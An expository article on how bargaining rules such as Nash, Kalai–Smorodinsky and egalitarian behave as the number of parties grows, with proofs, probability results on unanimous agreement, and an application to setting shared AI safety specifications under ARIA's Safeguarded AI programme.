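# How bargaining solutions behave as the number of parties grows large

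## The n-party bargaining problem and the main rules

Bargaining theory studies situations in which several parties would all do better with an agreement than without one, but prefer different agreements. Examples include firms splitting the profit from a joint venture and governments settling the terms of a treaty. A bargaining solution, or bargaining rule, picks one of the outcomes the group could agree on, given what each party would get without an agreement. John Nash proposed the best-known rule in 1950, and economists later proposed others, including the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules. Most intuition about these rules comes from two-party examples. The same formulas apply to any number of parties, but the outcomes can be very different when there are many, and some of the differences appear with only three.

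A bargaining rule can serve as a prediction or as advice. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that Nash meant his rule to describe the outcome rational negotiators reach, while others treat a rule as an arbitrator's recommendation and ask whether it is a good one. The arbitrator's interpretation is usually the relevant one with very many parties, because a million people cannot negotiate directly, but someone may still have to choose for them.

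### Options, utilities and the feasible set

Kıbrıs's running example is a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join it. They must agree on the tariff t, from 0 to 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. If they fail, the old tariff stays and the country remains outside. Each tariff is an option, and each side assigns a number, its utility, to every option and to failure, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers.

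These numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which give more information than a ranking. A party's utility for a lottery is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If a couple toss a coin to choose between the park and the cinema, someone with utility 1 for the park and 0 for the cinema has utility 1/2 for the toss. The scale has no natural zero or unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling all of one party's utilities, or adding 7 to each, doesn't change the preferences they represent.

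With n parties, each possible agreement yields a list of n utilities, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The feasible set S contains every list the parties could jointly reach, including by lottery. Allowing lotteries makes S convex, which means that if two lists lie in S, so does every point on the straight line between them. The disagreement point d = (d₁, …, dₙ) gives the utility each party gets if there is no agreement. The pair (S, d) defines the bargaining problem.

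Theorists usually add three conditions. The first is that S is closed and bounded, so that best points exist and nobody can gain without limit. The second is that some point of S gives every party strictly more than disagreement, which seems harder to justify for a million parties than for two. The third is free disposal, which means that one party's utility can always be lowered, at least down to its disagreement level, without affecting the others.

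An agreement needs every party's consent, and any single party can bring about d by refusing, so each party in effect holds a veto. This is why the theory imposes individual rationality, the condition that xᵢ ≥ dᵢ for every party i. Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, points out that no group smaller than the whole can accomplish anything on its own in this model. This hardly matters with two parties, since the only smaller groups are single persons, but it is a real restriction with three or more. Lensberg presumes that this is why Nash stated his theorem for two persons only.

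Converting options to utilities also discards nearly everything about the dispute. If a dispute over tariffs and a dispute over hospital beds produce the same S and d, every rule below selects the same utilities in both. The economist John Roemer and others have objected to this.

### Five rules

Write gᵢ = xᵢ − dᵢ for the gain of party i. The Nash rule chooses, among the individually rational points of S, the one that maximises

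g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ.

If anyone's gain is zero the whole product is zero, so the Nash rule always gives every party something. (Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and leaves the choice unchanged, which helps when n is large.) Nash justified the formula by listing four properties, or axioms, and proving that no other rule has all of them:

- Pareto optimality: no other feasible outcome helps one party without hurting another.
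- Symmetry: if exchanging the parties' positions leaves the problem unchanged, all parties get the same.
- Scale invariance: the outcome does not change when a party's utility is measured in other units.
- Contraction independence: if some outcomes drop out but the chosen one remains feasible, it remains the choice. (Nash's own name for this was independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

Kıbrıs gives the proof for two parties, and the same steps work for any n. By scale invariance, we can choose units in which d is (0, …, 0) and the Nash point is (1, …, 1). In these units, no point y of S has coordinates that sum to more than n. If one did, a small step from (1, …, 1) towards y would stay inside S, because S is convex, and would raise the product, because close to (1, …, 1) the product grows at the same rate as the sum. So S lies inside a larger symmetric set T, which consists of the points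 whose coordinates sum to at most n, cut off far below so that T is bounded. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require the solution to choose (1, …, 1) in T. Since that point is also in S, contraction independence requires the solution to choose it in S too.

Dropping the symmetry axiom allows weighted Nash rules, which raise each party i's gain to the power wᵢ before multiplying. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and represent the parties' bargaining power.

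Critics have disputed contraction independence more than any other axiom. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected in 1975 that it can make a party worse off when opportunities improve. Suppose two parties, who each get 0 without agreement, can reach (0, 1), (1, 0), (3/4, 3/4) and all mixtures of these. The Nash rule picks (3/4, 3/4). Now let (1, 0.7) become feasible as well. Each party's highest possible gain is still 1, and for any given gain of the first party, the second can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash rule now picks (1, 0.7), which lowers the second party's gain from 0.75 to 0.7.

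Their alternative starts from the ideal point, the list of the highest gains a₁, …, aₙ that each party could get separately while nobody falls below disagreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives every party the same fraction t of its ideal gain,

gᵢ = t × aᵢ for every i, with t as large as S allows.

In the example just given, both parties rise from 0.75 to about 0.77. For two parties, this is the only rule that satisfies Nash's first three axioms and individual monotonicity, which requires that expanding the feasible set never hurts a party if the other parties' ideal gains stay the same.

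Kalai's egalitarian rule of 1977 dispenses with the ideal point and gives equal gains outright:

gᵢ = t for every i, with t as large as S allows.

Under this rule, no party loses when the feasible set grows in any direction, but the rule is not scale invariant. Equal gains are meaningful only if the parties' units of utility are comparable, and the rule assumes they are.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules can both select an outcome where one party could still gain without another losing, a defect that becomes serious with three or more parties. Leximin avoids this defect. It first maximizes the smallest gain (this step alone is maximin), then maximizes the second smallest among the outcomes that achieve this, and so on up to the largest.

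The utilitarian rule maximises x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. It too needs comparable units. The disagreement point does not enter the formula, so the rule can leave a party below its disagreement utility unless one restricts the choice to individually rational outcomes.

The tariff negotiation illustrates these differences for two parties. Suppose failure is worth 0 to both, the Union's utility is 1 − t, and the candidate's is √t, which makes the candidate more risk-averse than the Union. The Nash rule then sets the tariff at 1/3, the utilitarian rule at 1/4, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules at about 0.38, where both sides have utility 0.62. If both utilities are instead linear, 1 − t and t, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all give 1/2, and the utilitarian total is the same at every tariff. Doubling the Union's utility to 2(1 − t) doesn't change its preferences, and the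 Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky tariffs stay at 1/2, but the egalitarian tariff rises to 2/3 and the utilitarian tariff becomes 0.

### Two camps

The simplest example with many parties has two options, A and B. Of the n parties, k gain 1 from A and nothing from B, and the other n − k gain 1 from B and nothing from A. If the parties don't agree, everyone gets 0. They can agree on a lottery that selects A with probability p and B otherwise, which gives each supporter of A an expected gain of p and each supporter of B an expected gain of 1 − p, so a bargaining rule only has to choose p.

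For the Nash rule the product of gains is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Its logarithm, k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p), is largest where k/p = (n − k)/(1 − p), and solving for p gives

p = k/n.

The result is the same as if the parties drew one name at random and let that person decide. Each party has a 1/n chance of being drawn.

Every party's ideal gain is 1, because its favourite option leaves the opposing camp exactly at its disagreement utility. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its ideal gain, so here it gives equal gains and coincides with the egalitarian rule. Both require p = 1 − p, so p = 1/2. Leximin also gives 1/2, because that value maximizes the smaller of p and 1 − p. None of these results depends on k.

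The utilitarian total is kp + (n − k)(1 − p), which is linear in p with slope 2k − n. If A has the larger camp, the slope is positive and the rule selects A with certainty. If the camps are the same size, every value of p gives the same total.

| Rule | Probability of A, 2 against 1 | Gain of the lone party | Probability of A, 999,999 against 1 | Gain of the lone party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |
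| Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian, leximin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With three parties, the Nash outcome lies between the other two, but with a million it is nearly indistinguishable from majority rule. The lone party keeps its formal veto and still gains something compared with disagreement, but its chance of getting its preferred outcome falls from one in three to one in a million. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, that chance stays at one half even after 999,997 more supporters of A join.

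The rules differ on whether it is meaningful to ask how much the lone party has at stake. Suppose B is worth 10 to the lone party instead of 1. For the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, this is only a change of units, so p does not change. The egalitarian rule now requires p = 10(1 − p), which raises the probability of A to 10/11. The higher stake makes the lone party less likely to get B, because it needs a smaller chance of B to match the others' gain. Under the utilitarian rule, the higher stake can help the lone party. With three parties, the rule switches from A to B because 10 exceeds 2, but with a million it still selects A.

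The example depends on lotteries. If the parties had to take A or B outright, either choice would leave one camp at zero, so the Nash product would be zero both times and the rule would rank A and B equally. Sharing a budget or taking turns can replace the lottery if each party's utility rises in proportion to its share.

### Safety specifications as a bargaining problem

The many-party case has a current application in artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers want to check AI systems mathematically against a safety specification, a formal statement of acceptable behaviour. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Someone has to pick the bound. A hospital and a steelworks may well want different bounds for an AI system that balances the electricity grid they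 share.

Related questions come up throughout AI development. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) raises them for the human feedback and written principles that developers use to train language models, and recommends social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, find such decisions at every stage, beginning with whether to build a system at all. They say stakeholders' preferences are usually combined implicitly or not at all.

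In October 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, asked in its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), which social choice mechanisms or "quantitative bargaining solutions" could best deal with irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. It offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project page lists six teams. Five work on neighbouring subjects, such as AI that follows the law and public deliberation over specifications. The sixth, led by Markus Brill, took on the problem of aggregating safety preferences.

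Members of Brill's team have so far leaned towards voting theory. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, including Brill, 2026) examines which options deserve society's consent. Each person reports utilities and a set of acceptable options, and the answer may contain any number of options, including none. One criterion admits every option that a fixed share of people approve. Another, the disapproval veto core, protects minorities by letting a group of s people out of n block an option if they all disapprove of it and all prefer more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the available options to it.

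Neither criterion multiplies or equalises gains, but in the example of the two camps the veto core selects the Nash outcome. Suppose the options are all the lotteries between A and B, and each person accepts only his or her favourite outright. The supporters of B all prefer a lower p and can together block every p above k/n, while the supporters of A can block every p below k/n. This leaves only p = k/n, which is the Nash outcome. The two approaches may differ in richer problems, because the veto core depends on rankings and approvals, while the Nash rule depends on the size of gains.

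ARIA's £59 million programme has changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that AI had advanced faster than expected when the programme was designed. The agency cancelled an £18 million machine-learning strand, moved the money into mathematical tools and later shifted its applications towards cybersecurity. The only call open on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs; the 2024 call is archived. In May 2026 Ammann, who now directs the programme, nevertheless repeated the request for quantitative bargaining solutions and extended it to cases where information about people's preferences is partial or uncertain, although ARIA had by then committed all the money for that part of the programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* still includes that part, and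 the programme is due to end in late 2027.

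## Whether any agreement acceptable to everyone exists

All the bargaining rules assume that some outcome gives every party more than its disagreement utility. Without one, the Nash product is zero at every individually rational point, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules return the disagreement point. Such an outcome becomes harder to find as the group grows, because each new party has a veto.

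### Random preferences

If each party is equally likely to gain or lose from an option, independently of the others, the probability that all n parties gain is 1/2ⁿ. That is one in eight for three parties and about one in a million for 20. Having more options doesn't help much if the parties must accept one as it stands. With ten independent options and 20 parties, the chance that at least one benefits everyone is only about 1 in 100,000.

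Lotteries help far more, because a party that loses from one option may gain enough from another. Write gᵢⱼ for party i's gain from option j, which is negative if the party prefers disagreement. A lottery that selects option j with probability pⱼ gives party i an expected gain of p₁gᵢ₁ + … + pₘgᵢₘ, and everyone accepts it if this sum is positive for every i. Suppose the gains are independent and continuous, and that a gain of any size is as likely as a loss of the same size. Cover (1966), in *The Probability that a Random Game is Unfair*, found the exact probability that an acceptable lottery exists. (Cover's subject was a game in which one player picks the lottery and an opponent picks the row of the table that pays least, which here is the least satisfied party.)

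The argument is easiest to see with three parties and two options. If we allow negative weights for now, the two weights (w₁, w₂) are a point in the plane. The points where a given party breaks even form a line through the origin, and the party gains on one side of it and loses on the other. The three parties' lines and the two axes, where a weight changes sign, make five lines through the origin, which cut the plane into ten sectors. Each sector has its own pattern of five signs, showing which parties gain and which weights are positive. An acceptable lottery exists exactly when one of the sectors has five plus signs, since we can then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

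There are 2⁵ = 32 conceivable patterns, and ten occur. Reversing all of one party's gains, or everyone's gains from one option, produces a table of gains that was just as likely as the original, and repeated reversals can turn any pattern into any other. So the all-plus pattern has the same chance as every other pattern of being among the ten, which is 10/32, or about 31%. Without lotteries, the chance is 23%.

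With n parties and m options, the lines become n + m hyperplanes through the origin of m-dimensional space. Let R(N, d) be the number of regions that N hyperplanes produce in d dimensions. When we add the last hyperplane, the N − 1 earlier ones cut it into R(N − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. Hence

R(N, d) = R(N − 1, d) + R(N − 1, d − 1).

One hyperplane makes two regions, and in one dimension there are never more than two. Starting from these values, the recursion gives

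R(N, d) = 2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The mathematician Ludwig Schläfli proved this in the nineteenth century. Setting N = n + m and d = m, and dividing by the 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ conceivable patterns, we get the probability that an acceptable lottery exists:

P = 2^−(n+m−1) × [C(n+m−1, 0) + C(n+m−1, 1) + … + C(n+m−1, m−1)].

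This is also the chance of getting at most m − 1 heads in n + m − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The formula gives 1/2ⁿ when there is one option and 1/2 when there are as many options as parties.

| Parties | One given option suits all | At least one of ten options suits all | Some lottery over ten options suits all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 74% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 3% |
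| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 8 × 10⁻³⁰ | 7 × 10⁻²¹ |

In large groups, a small increase in the number of options can make an agreement acceptable to everyone go from nearly impossible to nearly certain. With a million parties, increasing the number of options from 997,000 to 1,003,000 raises the probability that such an agreement exists from about 2% to about 98%.

An agreement acceptable to everyone may still give some parties very little. In *The value of random zero-sum games*, Cosson and Massoulié (2026) studied the largest gain that a lottery over the options can guarantee to every party, which is the gain that the egalitarian rule equalises. They proved that when there are as many options as parties, and gains are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, this gain is typically of order 1/n, where n is the number of parties. With 1,000 parties and 1,000 options, somebody gets no more than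 about a thousandth of a standard deviation under any rule, whereas a party's favourite option would give it about 3.2 standard deviations. With at least twice as many options as parties, the guaranteed gain is of order 1/√n or slightly more.

This depends little on the assumption that gains from different options are unrelated. A theorem published by J. G. Wendel in 1962 gives R(N, d)/2ᴺ as the probability that N random vectors in d dimensions all lie on the same side of some hyperplane through the origin. *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967) explains that the proof requires only general position, meaning no accidental alignments, and that reversing any of the vectors leaves the probabilities unchanged. If we treat each party's list of m gains as one vector, the gains within a list may therefore be correlated in any way. The theorem then gives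 an upper limit on P, since it ignores the requirement that the weights be positive. For 100 parties and ten options, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (Tikhomirov, 2023) points out that the exact formula needs continuous distributions. It therefore fails if many parties are exactly indifferent between an option and disagreement.

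The most important assumptions are therefore that the parties' preferences are unrelated and that disagreement is, on average, as good as the options.

### Pareto optimality rules out less and less

Unanimous improvements also become rare between one option and another. O'Neill (1981), in *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games*, considered n parties who each rank m options without ties, with all rankings equally likely. The expected number of Pareto-optimal options is

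m − C(m, 2)/2ⁿ⁻¹ + C(m, 3)/3ⁿ⁻¹ − … ,

with alternating signs up to the term C(m, m)/mⁿ⁻¹. The powers appear because a party puts a given option below k particular others with probability 1/(k + 1), and all n parties do so with probability 1/(k + 1)ⁿ. Out of ten options, on average 2.9 are Pareto optimal for two parties, 5.1 for three, 8.1 for five and 9.9 for ten.

*Maxima in Hypercubes* (Bai, Devroye and colleagues, 2005) traces the calculation to Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel and lists O'Neill among several people who rederived it. It also shows that, for a fixed number of parties n, the expected number of Pareto optimal options among m grows roughly as (log m)ⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!, which is far slower than m when n is small. With 1,000 options and three parties, only about 29 options are Pareto optimal on average. With 20 parties, on average fewer than one of the 1,000 is not Pareto optimal.

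Simulated elections show the same effect. In *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (2023), plurality voting went against a unanimous preference between two alternatives in 63% of elections with three voters and six alternatives. With ten or more voters, every voting system compared did so less than 1% of the time, because unanimous preferences had become so rare.

Allowing lotteries does not make Pareto optimality much more restrictive in large groups. A lottery can be better for everyone than an option that no single alternative beats, but Wendel's theorem limits how often this happens. For 100 parties with random preferences and ten options, the chance that some lottery over the other nine improves on a given option for everybody is at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. Pareto optimality remains a reasonable requirement, but nearly every option in such a group satisfies it, so the choice among them depends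 on the other axioms.

### Why real groups can do better

People tend to share some likes and dislikes, and even moderate overlap makes an option much more likely to suit everyone. Suppose each of n parties' gain from an option is the sum of the option's common merit, which is the same for everyone, and the party's private taste. Merit and tastes are independent draws from one continuous distribution, symmetric about zero, so any two parties' gains have a correlation of 1/2. Everyone gains if every private taste exceeds minus the merit. By symmetry, minus the merit has the same distribution as the tastes, so it is the smallest of these n + 1 numbers with probability 1/(n + 1). For 20 parties, a single option therefore suits everyone about 5% of the time, compared with about once in a million if their gains were independent. The chance still falls as parties are added, reaching about one in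 a million with a million parties.

Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2019), in *Bottom-up approaches to achieve Pareto optimal agreements in group decision making*, tested O'Neill's formula on 21 sets of real preferences, on subjects ranging from sushi to a Glasgow election. They formed groups of three to nine people. The share of Pareto-optimal outcomes rose with group size, but usually more slowly than the formula predicts. It was lower by 30 percentage points on average where conflict was low, 17 where it was moderate and 7 where it was high. (They call the growth exponential, which is loose, since the number cannot exceed m. It is the number of excluded options that shrinks exponentially, roughly halving with each new party once few are left.)

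These results concern small groups, and extending them to very large ones is risky. As Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues also note, if two parties have exactly opposite rankings, every outcome is Pareto optimal, whatever the rest of the group wants. Five options can be ranked in only 120 ways, so a group of a million people very likely includes such a pair. If their rankings are still opposite when disagreement is ranked alongside the options, one of them rejects every option the other accepts.

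In theory, side payments almost entirely remove the problem of multiplying vetoes. If utility is measured in money and winners can compensate losers, an option can satisfy everyone whenever its total gain is positive, which is one condition instead of n. With ten independent options and random gains, the probability that at least one has a positive total is 1 − 1/2¹⁰, or 99.9%, whether there are three parties or 100. But the winners must be able to pay, and the losers must regard money as adequate compensation, which is doubtful for a risk of death. Private information about the losses can also prevent a deal.

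A richer menu helps too, but by Cover's formula, it must gain roughly one independent option for each new party. A specification with 20 optional clauses allows over a million packages. But if each party's gain from a package is the sum of its gains from the clauses, and disagreement means adopting none, those packages provide only as much room for agreement as 20 separate options. If the parties can instead move each of 20 numerical limits slightly up or down from the status quo, and small changes have proportional effects, Wendel's theorem gives the exact probability that some change is one everyone likes. That probability is one half for 40 parties and falls quickly with more.

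### Choosing the disagreement point

The most effective way to make a universally acceptable agreement more likely is to make disagreement worse. If gains are again independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, but every party's disagreement utility is one standard deviation lower, each party's expected gain from a lottery over ten equally likely options has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32. Each party still loses from this lottery with a probability of about 0.0008, so 100 parties all accept it with a probability of about 92%. With the neutral disagreement point, the probability that any lottery would satisfy all 100 was 7 × 10⁻²¹.

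More generally, an inequality that Cosson and Massoulié prove for random games implies that if disagreement is t standard deviations worse than the average option for everyone, the chance that no acceptable lottery exists is at most n × exp(−mt²/2), where n is the number of parties and m is the number of options. For a million parties and t = 1, 37 options bring this chance below 1%. If disagreement is instead t standard deviations better than the average option, the chance that an acceptable lottery exists is at most m × exp(−nt²/2). With 100 parties and t = 1/2, an even chance would require more than 130,000 options.

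For a shared safety specification, this makes the choice of disagreement point as important as the choice of rule. One candidate is no deployment, where nobody uses the system unless the parties agree. This leaves a wide range of agreements acceptable to everyone if all the parties badly want the system and differ only over its limits, but none if even one party prefers no system to every version on offer. No deployment is a realistic disagreement point only if someone can prevent deployment. If the developer would go ahead under its own rules, the parties should expect those rules to apply if negotiations fail.

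The status quo is easier to describe, and nobody can complain of losing what they already have. But the status quo is often already a compromise among the same parties, and with many parties even a mediocre compromise is likely to be Pareto optimal. In that case no proposal can make everyone better off, and requiring unanimity preserves the status quo no matter how many people would benefit from a change.

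A default rule has the same difficulty if it is chosen from the same menu as the proposals. For 100 parties with unrelated preferences, almost every option on the menu is Pareto optimal, so whichever one is the default, the parties cannot all gain by leaving it. Whoever chooses the default therefore largely determines the specification.

A deliberately harsh default, such as a limit on risk so strict that the system is barely useful, gives the parties a reason to agree, provided they believe the authority would enforce it. However, their agreement is weaker evidence that the result is good, since it shows only that they prefer the result to something bad.

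A harsh default also affects who gets what. In the two-camp example with one supporter on each side, the Nash rule gives A and B equal chances. If disagreement leaves the supporter of B at −1 instead of 0, the gains become p and 2 − p, and their product is largest at p = 1. The rule then selects A with certainty, so the party that disagreement hurts more has no chance of getting B. A default that is equally bad for everyone would avoid such distortions, but identifying one requires comparing utilities between parties, which the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules otherwise make unnecessary.

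## How the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules lose efficiency with three or more parties

The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules raise all parties' utilities together and stop as soon as one party can gain no more. They can therefore waste part of what is available, because other parties might still have been able to gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule never wastes anything this way with two parties, but it sometimes does with three, and it nearly always does when a large group chooses among a few options.

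(The egalitarian rule can fail with only two. If one party can gain up to 1 and the other up to 2, independently of each other, it gives each of them 1.)

### The two-party theorem

Howard Raiffa proposed the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in 1953, long before Kalai and Smorodinsky characterised it. Roth pointed out in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979) that their two-party theorem needs only restricted monotonicity, which is weaker than individual monotonicity. Restricted monotonicity requires that nobody loses when the feasible set grows and the ideal point stays the same. With two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is still the only one that combines this condition with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance.

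To see why, choose units in which the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The rule then picks (t, t) for the largest feasible t. If t is 1, both parties get their ideal gains and neither can gain more. If t is below 1, suppose one outcome gave party 1 more than t and party 2 exactly t. A second outcome gives party 2 its ideal gain of 1. A lottery that nearly always selects the first outcome and occasionally the second would give both parties more than t, which contradicts the choice of t. So (t, t) is Pareto optimal.

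No other rule has all four properties. With free disposal, the feasible set S contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). The mixtures of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (t, t) form a symmetric subset of S with the same ideal point. On this subset, symmetry and Pareto optimality require the rule to choose (t, t). Restricted monotonicity then requires it to give each party at least t in S, and since (t, t) is Pareto optimal in S, neither party can get more.

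The lottery step in the two-party argument fails with three parties. If party 1 has utility to spare, giving party 2's favourite outcome a small probability may hurt party 3, who has none to spare.

### Roth's theorem

Roth proved that with three or more parties, no rule is Pareto optimal, symmetric and monotone for problems that share an ideal point. The theorem does not assume scale invariance, so it also applies to rules that compare utilities between parties, such as the egalitarian rule.

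Suppose some rule had all three properties. Let everyone get 0 without an agreement, and let S consist of all mixtures of that outcome with

p = (0, 1, 1, …, 1) and q = (1, 0, 1, …, 1).

Parties 1 and 2 want different options, p and q, and everyone else gets 1 from either. The Pareto-optimal outcomes are the lotteries between p and q, and all of them give party 3 a gain of 1, so the rule must do the same in S.

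Now let T be the set of all lists of gains between 0 and 1 that add up to at most n − 1. T is symmetric, so a symmetric and Pareto-optimal rule gives everyone (n − 1)/n. The gains in p and in q each add up to n − 1, so T contains S. Both problems have the ideal point (1, 1, …, 1). Restricted monotonicity therefore requires party 3 to get at least 1 in T, but it gets only (n − 1)/n, which is a contradiction.

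The conflict does not fade in large groups, even though the expansion reduces party 3's gain by a third with three parties and by only a millionth with a million. A different example has 999,999 parties: two camps of 499,999 and a single bystander. Each camp member gains 1 from its own camp's option and nothing from the other, while the bystander gains 1 from both. Pareto optimality therefore gives the bystander 1. If the feasible set expands to all lists of gains between 0 and 1 that add up to at most 500,000, the ideal point does not change, but symmetry and Pareto optimality now give everyone barely more than 1/2. The expansion thus reduces the bystander's gain by almost half.

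A rule must give up either monotonicity or Pareto optimality here, and the case for keeping Pareto optimality seems stronger. In the smaller problem, the bystander can receive its full gain without reducing anyone else's. In the larger one, other parties could use that gain, so it is not obviously unfair for the bystander to get less. The Nash rule keeps Pareto optimality, giving the bystander 1 in the smaller problem and about 1/2 in the larger. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules instead keep monotonicity, which leaves available gains unused.

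### What the rules do in Roth's example

A mixture that selects p with probability α and q with probability β gives party 1 a gain of β, party 2 a gain of α, and everyone else a gain of α + β. The egalitarian rule requires equal gains, and so does the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule here, because every party's ideal gain is 1. The gains are equal only if α and β are both zero, so without free disposal both rules return the disagreement point, even though a fair lottery between p and q would give parties 1 and 2 a gain of 1/2 each and everyone else a gain of 1.

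With free disposal, both rules can be satisfied by holding the fair lottery and then cutting the payoffs of parties 3 to n from 1 to 1/2, so that everyone gets 1/2. In a group of a million, 999,998 parties lose half of their possible gain, and the two who disagree get nothing in return. Suppose two factories dispute which of them a power grid should favour in a shortage, and nearly a million households benefit equally whichever it favours. Applying either rule literally would destroy half of the households' benefit.

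The result is still weakly Pareto optimal, which means that no other outcome is better for everybody at once. This is a very weak guarantee in a large group, because a single party that cannot gain any more is enough to satisfy it. (William Thomson's characterisation of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which concerns the arrival of new parties, also asks only for weak Pareto optimality.)

### Which problems avoid the waste

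In 1984, Hans Peters and Stef Tijs described a class of problems on which the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is Pareto optimal. In these problems, whenever an individually rational outcome is not Pareto optimal, every party that has less than its ideal gain could get more without lowering anyone else's utility (Driesen, Perea and Peters, 2009, *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with loss aversion*).

The condition works because the rule gives every party the same fraction t of its ideal gain, so if t is below 1, every party is below its ideal gain. If the outcome were not Pareto optimal, there would then be an improvement for each party that raises its gain without lowering anyone else's. A lottery with equal chances of these n improvements would give every party more than the fraction t, which contradicts t being as large as possible. Roth's example fails the condition because at (1/2, …, 1/2) party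 3 can gain more, but parties 1 and 2 cannot, even though they are also below their ideal gains.

With free disposal, all two-party problems meet the condition. Problems with any number of parties also meet it if anyone with something to spare can pass some of it to anyone else, even if part of it is lost in the transfer. Dividing a sum of money is the standard example.

The class that Driesen and colleagues call "rather large" excludes nearly all problems in which many people with different preferences choose among a few options and cannot compensate each other. To see why, suppose there are m options, each better than disagreement for everyone. To apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, we choose m numbers, namely m − 1 free probabilities and the fraction t. Every party that gets exactly the fraction t from the lottery adds one equation, and m numbers cannot satisfy more than m unrelated equations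 except by coincidence. So the lottery gives at most m parties exactly the fraction t. It gives all the others more, and the rule then takes the excess away. With ten options and a million parties, at least 999,990 could have more without anyone else getting less.

The waste can be large when interests are unrelated. Suppose two options are each worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to each of a million people, and all these amounts are independent. Someone cares almost only about the first option and someone else almost only about the second, so the most the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can guarantee everyone is about half their ideal gain, by tossing a fair coin. The rule limits everyone to that same fraction. The ideal gain averages 2/3, so people get 1/3 on average. The coin toss without this limit would give them 1/2, so the rule loses a third of the benefit. The egalitarian rule does much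 worse, because someone gains almost nothing from either option and the rule limits everyone to that person's gain, which is on the order of a thousandth.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule wastes less when interests are aligned. If everyone has the same favourite option, the ideal point is feasible and the rule selects it. If interests are only partly aligned, the count above still applies, but when some lottery gives everyone at least 95% of their ideal gain, the rule leaves nobody more than 5% short of theirs. The egalitarian rule can be wasteful even when interests are perfectly aligned. Lensberg considers three parties who can gain up to 1, 2 and 3 independently of each other, so the feasible set is a box with its upper corner at (1, 2, 3). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks that corner, but the egalitarian rule picks (1, 1, 1).

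The number of parties affects efficiency less than the number of different preferences. Parties whose utilities differ only in their units add the same equation, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule treats them as one. This is why it lost no efficiency in the example of the two camps, where a million people had only two kinds of preferences. A safety specification for a whole population is likely to be harder, because everyone lives under the same text, many people value its possible versions differently, and side payments are difficult to arrange.

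### Raising the remaining parties

The obvious way to restore efficiency is to continue after the first parties get stuck. Haruo Imai worked out how to do this in 1983, and *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen, 2016) restates the procedure. It expresses each party's gain as a fraction of its ideal gain and raises all the fractions together until some can rise no further. It then fixes those fractions and raises the others together until more get stuck, and continues until nobody can gain more. At least one party gets stuck in each round, so the procedure ends after at most n rounds. The result is leximin applied to fractions of ideal gains instead of the gains themselves.

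In Roth's example, everyone rises to 1/2 in the first round, after which parties 1 and 2 can rise no further. The rest then rise to 1, so the outcome is (1/2, 1/2, 1, …, 1), the same as under the Nash rule.

When a large group with varied preferences chooses among a few options, the first round normally settles the lottery, because the parties who get stuck give as many equations as there are unknowns. In later rounds, everyone else keeps what the lottery gives them. For the million people with two options, this raises the average gain from 1/3 to 1/2, but only two of them determine the lottery.

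Imai proved that this is the only rule that is Pareto optimal, scale invariant, anonymous (names do not matter), independent of options whose removal leaves the ideal point unchanged, and monotone in a narrower sense than Roth's. Imai's monotonicity protects party i only when the feasible set grows without changing which combinations of gains the other parties can reach. It does not apply to party 3 in Roth's proof, because expanding S to T changes what parties 1 and 2 can reach. Their gains add up to at most 1 in S, but they can both have 1 in T.

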